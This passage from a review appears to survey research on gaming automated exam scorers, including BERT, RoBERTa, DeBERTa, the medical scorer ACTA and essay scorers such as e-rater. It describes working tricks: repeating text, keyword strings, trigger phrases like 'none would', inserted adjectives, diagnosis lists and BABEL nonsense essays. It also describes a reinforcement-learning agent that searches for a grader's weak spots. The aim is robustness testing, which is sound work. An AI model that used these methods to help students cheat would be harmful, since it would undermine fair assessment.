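The three English models received the same lists of nouns from the question. Two rejected every list, and the third, trained on answers from 300 students, accepted 99%.

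The researchers suspected a fault and ran two checks. They first gave the artificial answers made from the 300-student set to the other two English models. The model trained on English workers rejected nearly all of them, and the one trained on all students rejected about as many of them as of its own, so the artificial answers were not the problem.

The second check tested the 300-student models on artificial answers in German, French and Spanish. A model trained only on English should give these no credit. The model for question 1 rejected almost all of them, but the models for questions 2 and 10 accepted almost all. Those two models seem to have had a default mark above zero.

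Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been too skewed for the models to learn what a wrong answer looks like. Only 14% of the 300 answers to question 2 and 17% of those to question 10 had a human mark of zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because zeros were just as rare in the full set of student answers to question 2 (13%), and the model trained on it rejected every noun list. The full set contained many more wrong answers, 168 against 43, so a model may need a certain number of wrong answers as well as a certain share.

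On question 10, models trained on sets with a larger share of zeros did reject more of the answers made of single words from unrelated text. Three training sets had 17% to 19% zeros, and their models rejected 0% to 19% of these answers. The other three had 33% to 40% zeros, and their models rejected 71% to 93%. However, there are only six models, and the sets also differ in language and in who wrote the answers.

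Models were usually harder to fool with words from unrelated text than with words from real answers on the other two questions, but the reverse was true on question 10. There, the model trained on all students rejected 18% of the answers made of unrelated single words and almost 100% of those made from students' words. The researchers don't explain this. It could happen if the model gave unfamiliar text a default mark above zero and familiar words lowered that mark.

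The stray spaces in the original answers to question 10 probably did not cause the model's weakness against unrelated text, because the Spanish model for this question, trained on newly collected answers, was almost as weak.

Kappa would not have shown which models could be gamed. The 300-student models for questions 1 and 10 both had a kappa of 0.56, but the question 1 model rejected every answer made of unrelated words, while the question 10 model accepted every one.

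The model trained on English workers' answers to question 2 has the opposite problem. It had the best rejection rates of the six, but its kappa was only 0.15, so it was nearly useless for marking. More than half of its training answers had scored zero. A model that gave every answer zero would have a perfect rejection rate, and one that often gives zero will reject a lot of nonsense even if it can't distinguish it from real answers.

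The study also suggests that gibberish accepted by one n-gram scorer may be rejected by another very similar one. Ding and colleagues' n-gram model gave marks to more than 90% of random character strings on question 2. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues' version, trained on all students, rejected about 94% or more of every type of character string on the same question. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different software and the later one built its strings from common character runs with realistic word lengths.

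### Copying and padding without knowing the answer

A student in an exam always has the question, so the most realistic of these artificial answers use only its text. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues made such answers by joining random runs of one to five words from the question until the answer reached a normal length.

On question 1, five of the six models rejected at least 95% of these answers. The Spanish model rejected only about 60% and gave full marks to nearly all the rest. On question 10, every model rejected fewer than half. The model trained on all students rejected 20% to 27%, so a student who submitted scraps of the question would have received some credit about three times in four. This gives some support to students who told The Verge that pasting the question into the answer box often worked, although Edgenuity used keyword rules and those students pasted the whole question.

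Lists of nouns from the question hardly ever worked. Apart from the two faulty 300-student models, every model rejected at least 98% of them, though 13 of the lists got a perfect score. A typical list for question 2, "minutes procedure student plastics ways validity", has only six words, whereas students wrote 59 on average. Answer length was one of the model's features, and the researchers think this may have influenced the result.

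The list also contains little of what a good answer would add, such as keeping the samples the same length or running more trials. The keyword strings in Ding and colleagues' experiment had a better chance of earning credit because they included nouns from students' answers.

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues also tried a method that Filighera and colleagues had used on a transformer. They took real answers that human markers had given zero and inserted a common adjective beside every noun, producing phrases such as "the experimental christian design". The models trained on all students still gave zero to 94% of these answers on question 1, but to only 45% on question 2 and 34% on question 10. Inserting adverbs was somewhat less effective on questions 2 and 10, perhaps because there were fewer of them and they lengthened the answers less.

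The researchers don't report scores for the same answers without the added adjectives. Some of those answers may have fooled the model already, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the adjectives.

### How much of this would work for a real student?

Most of the successful methods require something a cheating student doesn't have. Word n-grams from real answers reflect how often hundreds of other students used each phrase. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues acknowledge that a student wouldn't know this, but say a trustworthy scorer should reject such answers anyway. A student who has paid some attention in class could still guess many of the likely words, so the n-gram results may be a rough upper limit on what guessing could achieve.

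Shuffled answers are even less realistic as a way to cheat, because a student needs a correct answer to make one and would do better to submit it unchanged. Their high acceptance rate is still good evidence that a scorer makes little use of word order.

Both studies also count any mark above zero as acceptance, a low standard that most honest answers to these questions meet. On question 2, human markers gave at least one mark to 87% of the students' answers, while the model trained on those answers accepted 57% of the strings of single words drawn from them. An average student would therefore do better trying to answer the question, and only a student with no idea of the answer would gain from using the string. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues sometimes mention answers that got full marks, but neither study gives the average mark for each method, which would show how much a student could gain.

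Some of the artificial answers may deserve a mark, but neither group reports having people score them. Ding and colleagues give an example, made of five-word runs, that includes the words "pandas and koalas are specialist". A real student made the same point in better grammar, writing that the two animals are similar because both are specialist species. A lenient marker might give the artificial version partial credit.

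The risk is greatest on questions 5 and 6, which ask students to list biological concepts or processes, as Higgins and colleagues note in their study of word choice. A shuffled list can still be correct. On questions 7 and 8, students must draw a conclusion from a reading passage and support it with examples, so loose words are much less likely to deserve credit. An average over all ten questions mixes the two cases.

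Evidence from a real exam avoids some of these problems. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied an introductory programming course of about 600 students at a large American university. One exam question asked students to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. A simple model, trained on 500 to 600 marked answers per question, used pairs of neighbouring words to score each answer as right or wrong. Students had three attempts and learned after each one whether they had earned the mark. Two members of the research team later marked all 1,140 answers.

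On the first attempt, the model gave credit to 14.9% of the students whose answer was wrong. After three attempts, it had given credit to 32.9% of those who had never submitted a correct answer. Three independent attempts, each with a 14.9% chance of credit, would produce a rate of about 38%, so repeated chances are enough to explain the rise. Many students who were truly wrong changed the meaning of their answer between attempts instead of rewording it, which Azad and colleagues call taking "shots in the dark".

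The students were guessing at what the code did, and Azad and colleagues don't report any keyword strings. But they attribute the model's 89% accuracy to technical words such as "count" and "even", which are good signs of a correct answer. Keyword strings exploit this reliance on technical words.

Whether students try keyword strings depends partly on how they think the scorer works. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed and interviewed students about a short-answer grader used in a computer science course. The grader was about 90% accurate and decided credit for homework and exams. They found that mistaken theories about the grader could lead students to write worse answers. According to Orgill (2026), one of these theories was that the grader checked only for keywords.

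The two studies share two authors and describe graders of similar accuracy, so this may have been the same word-pair model or a closely related one. If so, the students were wrong about the details but had correctly noticed that the grader depended heavily on vocabulary.

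## Did fine-tuned transformers solve the problem?

Fine-tuned transformers solved only part of the problem. One built to score medical exams accepts few answers made of words from the question, but it has accepted about half of the answers that list several possibilities, one of them correct. In one study, transformers that mark school science answers accepted most long strings of random words, and they passed wrong answers far more often when the same text appeared three times.

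### How the medical scorer compares answers

Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023), in *ACTA*, explain how they taught the medical scorer which answers to treat as similar. They started from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that turns a whole sentence into one vector, called a sentence embedding. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developers pair every marked answer with every other answer to the same question. They label a pair "same" if both answers are correct or both are incorrect, and "different" otherwise.
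2. Sentence-BERT produces a vector for each answer. The distance *d* between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
3. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. The penalty is *d*² for a "same" pair and max(0, 0.5 − *d*)² for a "different" pair.
4. ACTA then marks a new answer by copying the mark of the closest marked answer to that question. If the cosine between the two falls below a set threshold, the new answer goes to a human marker instead.

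At a distance of 0.2, for example, a "same" pair has a penalty of 0.04, so training pulls the two answers closer together. A "different" pair at that distance has a penalty of 0.09, so training pushes them apart until they are 0.5 apart and the penalty reaches zero.

This lets ACTA match correct answers that share no words, which a keyword rule can't do. For example, "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" are both correct answers to the same question, so training brings their vectors together. However, all the training pairs come from real students' answers, so the model isn't directly trained on where to place unconnected words or a list of competing diagnoses.

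The threshold decides how many unusual answers a human sees. Suen and colleagues tested ACTA on about 2,500 answers to 71 questions and measured its accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct answers passed / (2 × correct answers passed + wrong answers passed + correct answers failed)

With a strict threshold of 0.95 and the most training data, ACTA sent 172 answers (about 7%) to human markers and had an F1 of 0.97 out of a possible 1 on the rest. With a threshold of 0.65, it sent at most one answer to a human, and its F1 was about 0.95 even with the least training data.

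For honest answers, a low threshold avoids nearly all human marking with little loss of accuracy. But it also removes a check that might catch gaming.

### Six ways to answer without knowing

Baldwin and colleagues (2025) tried to game a similarity-based medical scorer in *The Vulnerability of AI-Based Scoring Systems to Gaming Strategies*. As Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues report, five of their six strategies used only the question's description of the patient:

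- a random selection of words
- a continuous run of words
- a random selection of the medical terms
- keywords that a subject expert had picked out
- a summary written by GPT-3.5

These strategies succeeded between 6% and 16% of the time. The sixth strategy, listing several answers with only one correct, succeeded 57% of the time.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, including Baldwin, then tested similar strategies on ACTA. They had 36,735 real answers to 71 questions, or about 500 per question, from 24,235 students who took an end-of-semester exam at medical schools in the United States and Canada. They trained ACTA on roughly 70% of the real answers and tested it on the rest and on their artificial answers.

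| Artificial answer | Number tested | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the patient description | 14,657 | 6.1% |
| ChatGPT summary of the description | 573 | 18.9% |
| Correct answer mixed with plausible wrong ones | 584 | 43.5% |

On the real answers, ACTA's F1 was 0.98. These are its results before the researchers retrained it to resist gaming.

Summaries may do better than loose words because a good summary picks out the facts that point to the diagnosis and sometimes includes part of the answer. For a question whose correct answer was "Hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency", one artificial answer read "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis". A student would not normally have ChatGPT in the exam room, but could write a summary like this by hand.

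The success rate probably varies a lot between questions. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plotted the answer vectors for two questions. The gaming answers overlapped with the correct answers on one question and lay mostly apart from them on the other. They don't report false positive rates for individual questions, so copied words may work quite often on some questions even though the average rate is 6.1%.

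### Why a list of diagnoses works best

A list of rival diagnoses contains a complete correct answer, but words from the patient description usually don't, because the question asks students to name something the description leaves out. A string such as "weakness fingers infection reflexes" has no obvious match among the marked answers, while "Guillain-Barré syndrome, multiple sclerosis" has a very good one.

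If markers have already rejected "multiple sclerosis", the list is about as close to a wrong answer as to a right one. It then has about an even chance of being accepted, which would roughly produce the observed rates of 43.5% and 57%. GPT-4, which doesn't match answers in this way, accepted hardly any of these lists in a small test.

A strict threshold ought to send many lists to a human. If a list's vector is again roughly the sum of its answers' vectors, and two listed answers have a cosine of *c* with each other, the cosine between the list and each answer is:

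√((1 + *c*) / 2)

Training pushes right and wrong answers apart until their cosine similarity, *c*, is about 0.5, which gives the list a similarity of 0.87 to each. A grader with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore send the list to a human, but one with a threshold of 0.65 would not. The list would reach 0.95 only if *c* were about 0.8, which training is meant to prevent.

ACTA nevertheless marked 43.5% of the lists correct. Either it was using a lower threshold or the vectors for real lists don't behave like simple sums. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues mention an operational threshold but don't give its value or the number of gaming answers that fell below it. Testing the same lists at several thresholds would show how much protection human review already provides.

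### What a 6% success rate is worth

Compared with guessing on a multiple-choice exam, ACTA is hard to game with words from the question. A student who knows none of the answers and copies random words from every patient description would expect about three marks on a 50-question exam. Guessing on a five-option multiple-choice exam of the same length would earn ten on average.

The pass rate for copied words looks less reassuring when compared with the pass rate for honest wrong answers. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't report the second rate, but the F1 score allows a rough estimate. Suppose about 65% of answers were correct, as in Suen and colleagues' data, and ACTA was equally likely to err by passing a wrong answer as by failing a correct one. It then passed about 3% of honest wrong answers. Even if all its errors were wrong answers that it passed, the rate would be just under 6%.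 Copied words may therefore pass about twice as often as honest wrong answers.

One likely reason is that students tend to make the same mistakes. Fewer than half of the 12,508 answers in Suen and colleagues' data were unique, so human graders have often already marked a given wrong diagnosis "incorrect", which is not true of a random string.

Whether copying words helps a student also depends on how the exam board uses the scores. Suen and colleagues intend human experts to review the answers of students who score near or below the pass mark. A student who knew nothing would still fail after earning three marks from copied words, and a human would then read the answers. A student who passes comfortably and copies words only on the few questions they can't answer is more likely to keep the extra marks.

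The researchers made sure that each list contained a correct answer, so a student would need some knowledge to write a similar one. If a student is torn between two diagnoses and one is right, picking at random has a 50% chance of success. Judging by the two studies, listing both would work about as often. With four candidates, a random pick succeeds only 25% of the time, so a list would be much better if it still worked about half the time. But longer lists may work less often, and the researchers didn't break down either success rate by length.

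### Word order, keywords and length

Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, tested a different kind of transformer grader, a RoBERTa model already trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. They trained it further to mark students' answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. One version was trained on SciEntsBank and another on Beetle, a set of students' answers to a tutoring system's questions about electricity.

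They then altered the test answers. In one test, they shuffled the words, so that "there is a damaged bulb" became "bulb there damaged is a". In another, they also removed everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which turned a correct answer into something close to a keyword string. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many correct answers the grader still accepted.

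| Test answers | As written | Shuffled | Shuffled keywords only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle, familiar questions | 89% | 59% | 38% |
| Beetle, new questions | 63% | 39% | 25% |
| SciEntsBank, familiar questions | 75% | 70% | 63% |
| SciEntsBank, new questions | 87% | 87% | 54% |
| SciEntsBank, new subjects | 73% | 72% | 60% |

Shuffling the words greatly reduced the grader's performance on Beetle but barely affected it on SciEntsBank. Willms and Padó suggest that this is because many Beetle questions concern electrical circuits, where it matters what is connected to what. If so, the grader learned to use word order when it helped in grading the training answers, much as BERT-type models did in the grammar-judgment tests.

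On SciEntsBank, the grader still accepted more than half of the correct answers when they were reduced to shuffled keywords. Students would need to know the right keywords, and some of these strings may deserve a mark, since anyone could reassemble "bulb damaged is". Willms and Padó didn't ask human markers whether they would accept them. But the grader also accepted about half of the correct answers with every noun removed, even though this cuts important information, turning "there is a damaged bulb" into "there is a damaged".

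Repetition is a greater concern because it requires no knowledge. When Willms and Padó wrote each wrong answer twice, the false positive rate on familiar Beetle questions rose from 10% to 26%, and with three copies it reached 38%. The pattern was the same on all five test sets, where 38% to 51% of wrong answers passed when written three times.

The grader had probably learned that longer answers tend to be better. In the Beetle training data, the median correct answer had 54 characters and the median incorrect one 41. In SciEntsBank, the medians were 60 and 51. These differences are small, but the researchers found a large effect when they gave the grader meaningless strings of words drawn at random from the vocabulary of the test sets:

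| Length of random string | Rejected, Beetle | Rejected, SciEntsBank |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Average | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Long | 43.0% | 33.0% |

The grader accepted most of the long strings. One was 93 words long, while answers in SciEntsBank average about a dozen. The grader seems to apply the link between length and quality to text where it no longer holds. Willms and Padó recommend that a human review all unusually long answers.

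ACTA's 6% false positive rate for copied words looks much better than these results, but the comparison can't show which design is safer because the systems differ in more than their transformers. ACTA has hundreds of marked answers to each question, including many wrong ones, and can match a strange string to any of them. Willms and Padó's grader compares each answer with reference answers that are all correct. The random strings used to test the two systems also differ in length and vocabulary.

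### A program that searches for weaknesses

Researchers who write gaming answers by hand find only the weaknesses they think of. In *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, Condor and Pardos (2024) used reinforcement learning to search for weaknesses automatically. This method trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, with a numerical reward for actions that work.

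They targeted a BERT model that scored answers to one middle-school science question, about how the pitch of a tapped glass full of water compares with that of an empty one. Experts had rated 1,313 answers from 1 to 5. The model's weighted kappa on held-out answers was 0.79, which would usually count as good agreement.

The agent started with a real student's answer. At each step, it could add a phrase from a fixed list to the beginning or end, or delete a fifth of the text. It stopped when the answer reached a target rating or after eight steps. The reward for each step was:

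reward = 3 × (new expected rating − old expected rating) − 1

The expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. A change that raised it from 2.5 to 3.5 earned a reward of 2, and a change with no effect earned −1, so the agent learned to reach a high rating in as few steps as possible.

Condor and Pardos first gave the agent ten helpful phrases from the marking scheme, such as "water is more dense". They then replaced these with ten unhelpful phrases, which used relevant words but should not have raised the mark. In a third experiment, the agent could choose from all twenty. For each experiment, they analysed the 5% of attempts with the highest total reward.

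With only unhelpful phrases available, the agent still reached the target rating in these attempts, after about three steps on average. The phrase "sound is more dense" made up 84% of its actions, and it repeated an action in 87% of the attempts. The marking scheme lists this phrase as a typical misunderstanding. Condor and Pardos think the model credited it because it includes the relevant words "more dense".

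Even with the helpful phrases, the agent repeated itself in 26% of the best attempts. When it had all twenty phrases, it mostly chose helpful ones, but about 10% of its additions were unhelpful. One student had written only "i dont know", and the agent reached the target by adding one true statement about pitch, "water has more mass" twice, and "sound is more dense" once.

These percentages describe the agent's most successful attempts, so they don't measure how often the trick would work on an average answer. Condor and Pardos also studied only one question, and the agent practised for 75,000 steps in each training run, which no student could do. But the trick is simple enough for a student to use by accident. For example, a student who believes that sound is dense and says so twice might get a better mark.

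Changing to a transformer did not remove the effect of repetition, which raised marks on Willms and Padó's RoBERTa and on this BERT model, as it had on engines from the ASAP-SAS competition.

### Trigger phrases and stray adjectives

Some attacks on transformers use words that have nothing to do with the question. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) searched for short "trigger" phrases that would make a BERT grader accept wrong answers. The search starts with a meaningless phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in words that push the grader towards "correct". The search requires access to a grader's inner workings, but anyone can use the resulting phrase.

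The most effective triggers had two words. Putting "none would" before each wrong SciEntsBank answer raised the false positive rate from 12% to 21% on familiar questions and from 27% to 37.5% on new ones. The researchers found the triggers using Beetle answers, so a student wouldn't need the exam's own data to find one. Some triggers also worked on a second BERT grader that hadn't been used to find them, where "nowhere changes" raised the rate on new questions to 50%.

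Filighera and colleagues conclude that students could pass an exam with a 50% pass mark without giving a single correct answer. This would be true only if the students' wrong answers resembled those in the test set. Many of the wrong answers that the model accepted because of the triggers showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic, so a student with nothing relevant to say would probably do worse.

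Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) later looked for a less conspicuous method in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They inserted common adjectives and adverbs before nouns and verbs in wrong answers. One student had written that a root grew first "because it needs to help the plant stand up". Adding "immediately" before "needs" changed the mark from incorrect to correct.

Inserting words lowered the accuracy of BERT and T5, another transformer, by 10 to 22 percentage points across the tasks tested, and by 10 to 21 points on short-answer grading. The researchers tried many words in every suitable position and counted a wrong answer as fooling the model if any insertion worked, so a student who had to choose one adverb in advance would gain less.

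Unlike keyword strings, which keep the relevant vocabulary without forming a sentence, inserted adjectives and adverbs leave the student's sentence intact and add nothing to the answer. These insertions exploit accidental patterns in the training data. "Higher", one of the most effective adjectives, occurred 75 times in correct SciEntsBank answers and 27 times in all other answers. Other effective words hardly occurred in the training data at all.

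The insertions mostly worked on answers that were already close to passing. Before the change, BERT had typically put the probability that these answers were incorrect at 45% to 65%, compared with 80% or more for most of the wrong answers it classified correctly. Filighera and colleagues therefore recommend sending low-confidence answers to a human, though people may not notice the trick either. Experienced graders found the altered answers less natural than the originals, but the study found no sign that they were more likely to suspect cheating.

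## Do essay scorers accept incoherent text too?

Many essay scorers accept incoherent text, and some also accept fluent sentences that mean nothing. Unlike short-answer scorers, essay scorers also have to grade how well a student writes, which they do using features they can measure. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) gives examples from older scorers, which used connectives such as "therefore" as a sign of a structured argument and average sentence length as a sign of rich language. Longer essays also tend to get higher marks.

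Unlike a keyword string, which has no sentences, nonsense written for an essay scorer can have correct grammar, long words and several paragraphs but no content.

### Experts try to trick e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using its essay scorer, e-rater, on the GRE, an American test for postgraduate admission, in 2008. Some years earlier, its researchers had invited people who knew about writing to trick the program. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told the writers how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it looked for. They asked for two essays on each question, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low.

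Twenty-seven people, including linguistics professors, students and ETS assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays on four GRE questions. E-rater and two trained markers, who didn't know what each writer was trying to do, scored every essay from 1 to 6. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the average of the two human scores.

The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high, and it did so for 26. It was too high by at least one mark in 20 cases, and by three or more in three. The writers had less success getting e-rater to score essays too low. They expected this for 24 essays, but it happened with only ten, and never by more than two marks.

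Repetition worked best. Writers succeeded by repeating the same paragraphs several times, or by repeating a single paragraph and each time slightly rewording its first sentence, replacing a few key words and reordering the other sentences. Some also succeeded by rambling, missing the point or using faulty logic while keeping the relevant vocabulary and complex sentences that e-rater scored highly.

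Nobody wrote an honest version of each essay for comparison, so these gaps don't measure how much the trick raised the scores. Machines and people also disagree about ordinary essays, so some of the smaller gaps may have had nothing to do with the trick. But ordinary disagreement would not match the writers' predictions in 26 of 30 cases. The writers also knew much more about the scorer than most test-takers do.

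Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail if it were the only marker in an important exam. Later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human markers, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues explain in *Stumping e-rater* (2014).

### The BABEL generator

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that computer-generated essays can get high scores. His BABEL generator takes three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of obscure words. For example, an essay generated from "laughter", "benefits" and "relationship" included the statement "looney is the most fundamental concession of human life", attributed to Oscar Wilde.

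Perelman says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he wanted to show that students could get a high score on any paper, however incoherent, by adding the features scorers measure. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* that he showed in 2014 that e-rater consistently gave essays from the BABEL generator 5 or 6 out of 6.

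This is strong evidence about e-rater but weaker evidence about students, because they can't run the generator in an exam room and would find its style hard to imitate. Memorising an essay template with gaps for topic words is more practical. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) report that some test-takers do this in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*.

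ETS's defence is that e-rater doesn't mark GRE essays by itself. When ETS introduced e-rater to the GRE, it used the program's score only to check a human's. If the two differed by more than half a mark, a second person read the essay and the student received the average of the two human scores. So if e-rater gave a BABEL essay 6 and a person gave it 1, the 6 would not count. ETS researchers also developed a warning flag for BABEL essays.

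Those safeguards should protect an exam that uses them, but they don't make the scorer better at recognising nonsense. They also don't help where a machine marks alone, as in Singla and colleagues' example of Ohio's public schools.

### BABEL essays and neural scorers

Kabra and colleagues tested whether newer scorers had the same weakness, in a study first titled *Calling Out Bluff*. They used ASAP-AES, a public set of American school essays on eight questions, which has the same sponsor as ASAP-SAS. Four of the five scorers they tested were neural networks. The fifth, EASE, used hand-designed features, such as the words an essay shares with the question.

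The table shows the share of the available mark range that each scorer gave to BABEL essays, calculated from the averages Kabra and colleagues report. The first group of questions asks about a reading passage, as some ASAP-SAS questions do, and real answers average 109 to 180 words, compared with 205 to 710 words for the second group.

| Scorer | Questions 3 to 6 | Questions 1, 2, 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
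| BERT with added features | 95% | 89% |
| Memory network, which stores marked essays for comparison | 99% | 63% |
| EASE | 60% | 71% |
| LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence | 45% | 46% |
| SkipFlow, a similar network designed to track coherence | 33% | 34% |

Every scorer gave BABEL essays some credit, although Kabra and colleagues hold that the essays deserved zero. The BERT scorer gave them the highest scores overall, even though its developers had trained it to deal with shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays. In the paper's results, the BERT scorer and the memory network gave at least 60% of the score range on every question, EASE did so on seven of the eight, and the other two scorers never did. Kabra and colleagues nevertheless write that almost all the models gave at least 60%.

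The two most generous scorers gave BABEL text even higher marks on questions about a reading passage, even though it can contain little from the passage beyond the three keywords. Length might be part of the reason, if the generated essays were much longer than real answers.

The researchers also made smaller changes to real essays, adding, deleting or reordering up to a quarter of the text. EASE gave a higher mark to about 80% of the altered essays, but the LSTM did so for fewer than 10%. Overall, adding sentences relevant to the question had much the same effect as adding lines from song lyrics and political speeches.

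Two hundred people then scored essays with some of the same alterations. About 92% marked an essay down for added song lyrics, but only 69% did so for shuffled sentences, and 14.5% preferred the shuffled version. So a scorer whose marks hardly change when sentences are shuffled is closer to human judgment than one that gives a BABEL essay nearly full marks.

### Overstable and oversensitive

Singla and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the previous study, examined why neural essay scorers make these mistakes. They call a scorer "overstable" if large changes to an essay hardly affect its score, and "oversensitive" if a small change affects it a lot. They tested three scorers (SkipFlow, a memory network and a simpler BERT model) on 100 essays for each of the eight questions.

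Shuffling the sentences changed scores by only 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. About half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling the words had similar results.

To choose which words to delete, they used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words. It starts from an empty input, moves gradually towards the full essay, and measures how much each word contributes to the score along the way. They then deleted words, starting with those that contributed least. BERT's agreement with human markers stayed at 95% or more of its original level after they removed a quarter of the words, and the other two scorers tolerated even more deletions.

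In one example, they kept only the most important 40% of an essay's words and put them in random order. SkipFlow's score rose from 25 to 26 out of 30, the memory network's fell from 16 to 15, and BERT's rose from 4 to 5. No student could choose the words this way without access to the scorer. But the example shows that selected words in random order can earn nearly the same score as the full essay, and keyword strings earn marks in the same way.

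To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for trigger phrases much as Filighera and colleagues had for short answers. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by half the scale on average. Singla and colleagues say that as few as three words could change the scores of about 99% of essays, but on the five questions they list, the best three-word triggers raised between 41% and 100% of scores.

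The triggers worked best on question 4, which has the shortest answers, and worst on question 8, which has the longest. They raised 89% to 100% of scores on question 4, depending on the scorer, but only 41% to 46% on question 8. Three words make up nearly 3% of a typical answer to question 4 and less than 0.5% of one to question 8. The two questions also have different marking scales, so length may not fully explain the difference. If length does matter, short answers should be even more vulnerable, because three words would be about 7% of a typical ASAP-SAS answer.

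Singla and colleagues also challenge the idea that obscure vocabulary explains BABEL's success. In their scorers, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered an essay's score, while common ones such as "celebration" raised it. Perelman's finding could still hold for e-rater, which is a different program with its own measures of vocabulary. Neural scorers could also still reward BABEL essays for their common words or their length.

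Lottridge and colleagues compared how older scorers and deep-learning ones handled several gaming strategies. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Large Language Models* cites their work as showing that BERT was not robust to gamed essays, random shuffling and BABEL text. That agrees with the BERT results in the two studies above, but a more recent transformer produced very different results on shuffled words.

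### Duplication fools a more accurate scorer

Ravindran and Choi, both at ETS, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. On 10,356 other essays, the model's weighted kappa with human markers was 0.87. Singla and colleagues' scorers all had lower kappas, but they were tested on different essays. Ravindran and Choi then altered their test essays and measured the average change in score on a scale of 1 to 6.

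| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Written twice | +0.93 |
| Written three times | +1.28 |
| Words in random order | −2.10 |
| Passages between line breaks in random order | −0.06 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| A pompous but empty paragraph added | −0.05 |

Nearly 80% of essays gained at least one mark when their text appeared twice. Middling essays gained most from repetition. Essays that human markers had given 3 rose by an average of 1.49 marks when the text appeared three times, while those given 6 hardly changed because they were already at the top of the scale. A student near a pass mark in the middle of the scale would therefore have the most to gain.

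Scrambling the words lowered the scores of essays with a human mark of 6 by more than four marks on average, so the DeBERTa scorer was using word order. DeBERTa is newer than BERT and was trained on far more essays than the roughly 700 to 1,800 available for each ASAP-AES question. Either difference might explain why it responded to word order when Singla and colleagues' BERT didn't, but nobody has tested the two models on the same essays. The DeBERTa scorer was still vulnerable to duplication, which leaves the word order within each copy intact.

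A model's input limit can also affect whether duplicating an essay raises its score. BERT normally processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may not process the second copy of a long essay. Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa could process more than 24,000, enough for three copies of the longest essay in their data. Without the limit, a scorer can process whole essays, but students can also benefit from repeating them.

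The added words had little effect, but this is only weak evidence that keyword strings would fail on short-answer questions. Ravindran and Choi picked ten words at random from the 100 most typical of high-scoring essays, whatever the topic. One selection included "theatre", "platforms" and "extracurriculars". A student trying to game a short-answer question would choose words that belong in the answer, and ten words would make up a much larger share of a short answer than of an essay.

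Some large language models may instead grade short text too generously. *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks that students without technical knowledge might try. Simple attacks deceived a BERT-based scorer. A scorer based on Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, was less susceptible but still gave relatively high grades to some attacks. Google's Gemini agreed well with human markers but could give undeservedly high grades to "small sentences".

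### Which results apply to short answers?

Repeating text raises scores for both essays and short answers, on older engines and on transformers. Favoring length makes more sense when scoring essays, because a longer essay can develop an argument further.

Essay-scoring results for shuffled words also apply to short-answer grading, although they vary between models in both tasks. Results for shuffled sentences are less relevant because many short answers have only one sentence, and a list of separate facts may be just as correct in a different order.

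BABEL's success depends more on style. A scorer trained on content marks should be less likely to reward complex sentences, and a BABEL essay contains few of the facts that a good answer needs. No study covered here tested BABEL text on a short-answer scorer. The closest evidence is from Willms and Padó, whose grader accepted most long strings of random words. Those strings had no grammar, so length may be a bigger danger than sophisticated style.

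In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a recent scoring system that avoided the length problem. It graded a skills test that asks students how they would handle situations such as a dispute between classmates. The answers averaged 54 words, about as long as those in ASAP-SAS. Models from the GPT-5 family checked each answer for features such as collaborative behaviour, and a statistical formula converted the results into a score from 1 to 5.

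Writing each of 545 answers twice lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, the reverse of what Ravindran and Choi found. Adding a sentence that restated the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, at 3.12. The design probably explains this, because repeating an answer adds no new behaviour. Walsh and Ivan suggest that duplication lowered scores because it made the answers less clear.

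Their system did give some credit for a stock phrase. The researchers added a sentence to every answer that promised to approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental way, and the average score rose to 3.28. The spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests weaker answers gained most. The sentence is relevant to many of the scenarios, so part of the gain may be deserved, but a student could memorise and use it without thinking about the question.

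## Are large language models harder to fool with keywords?

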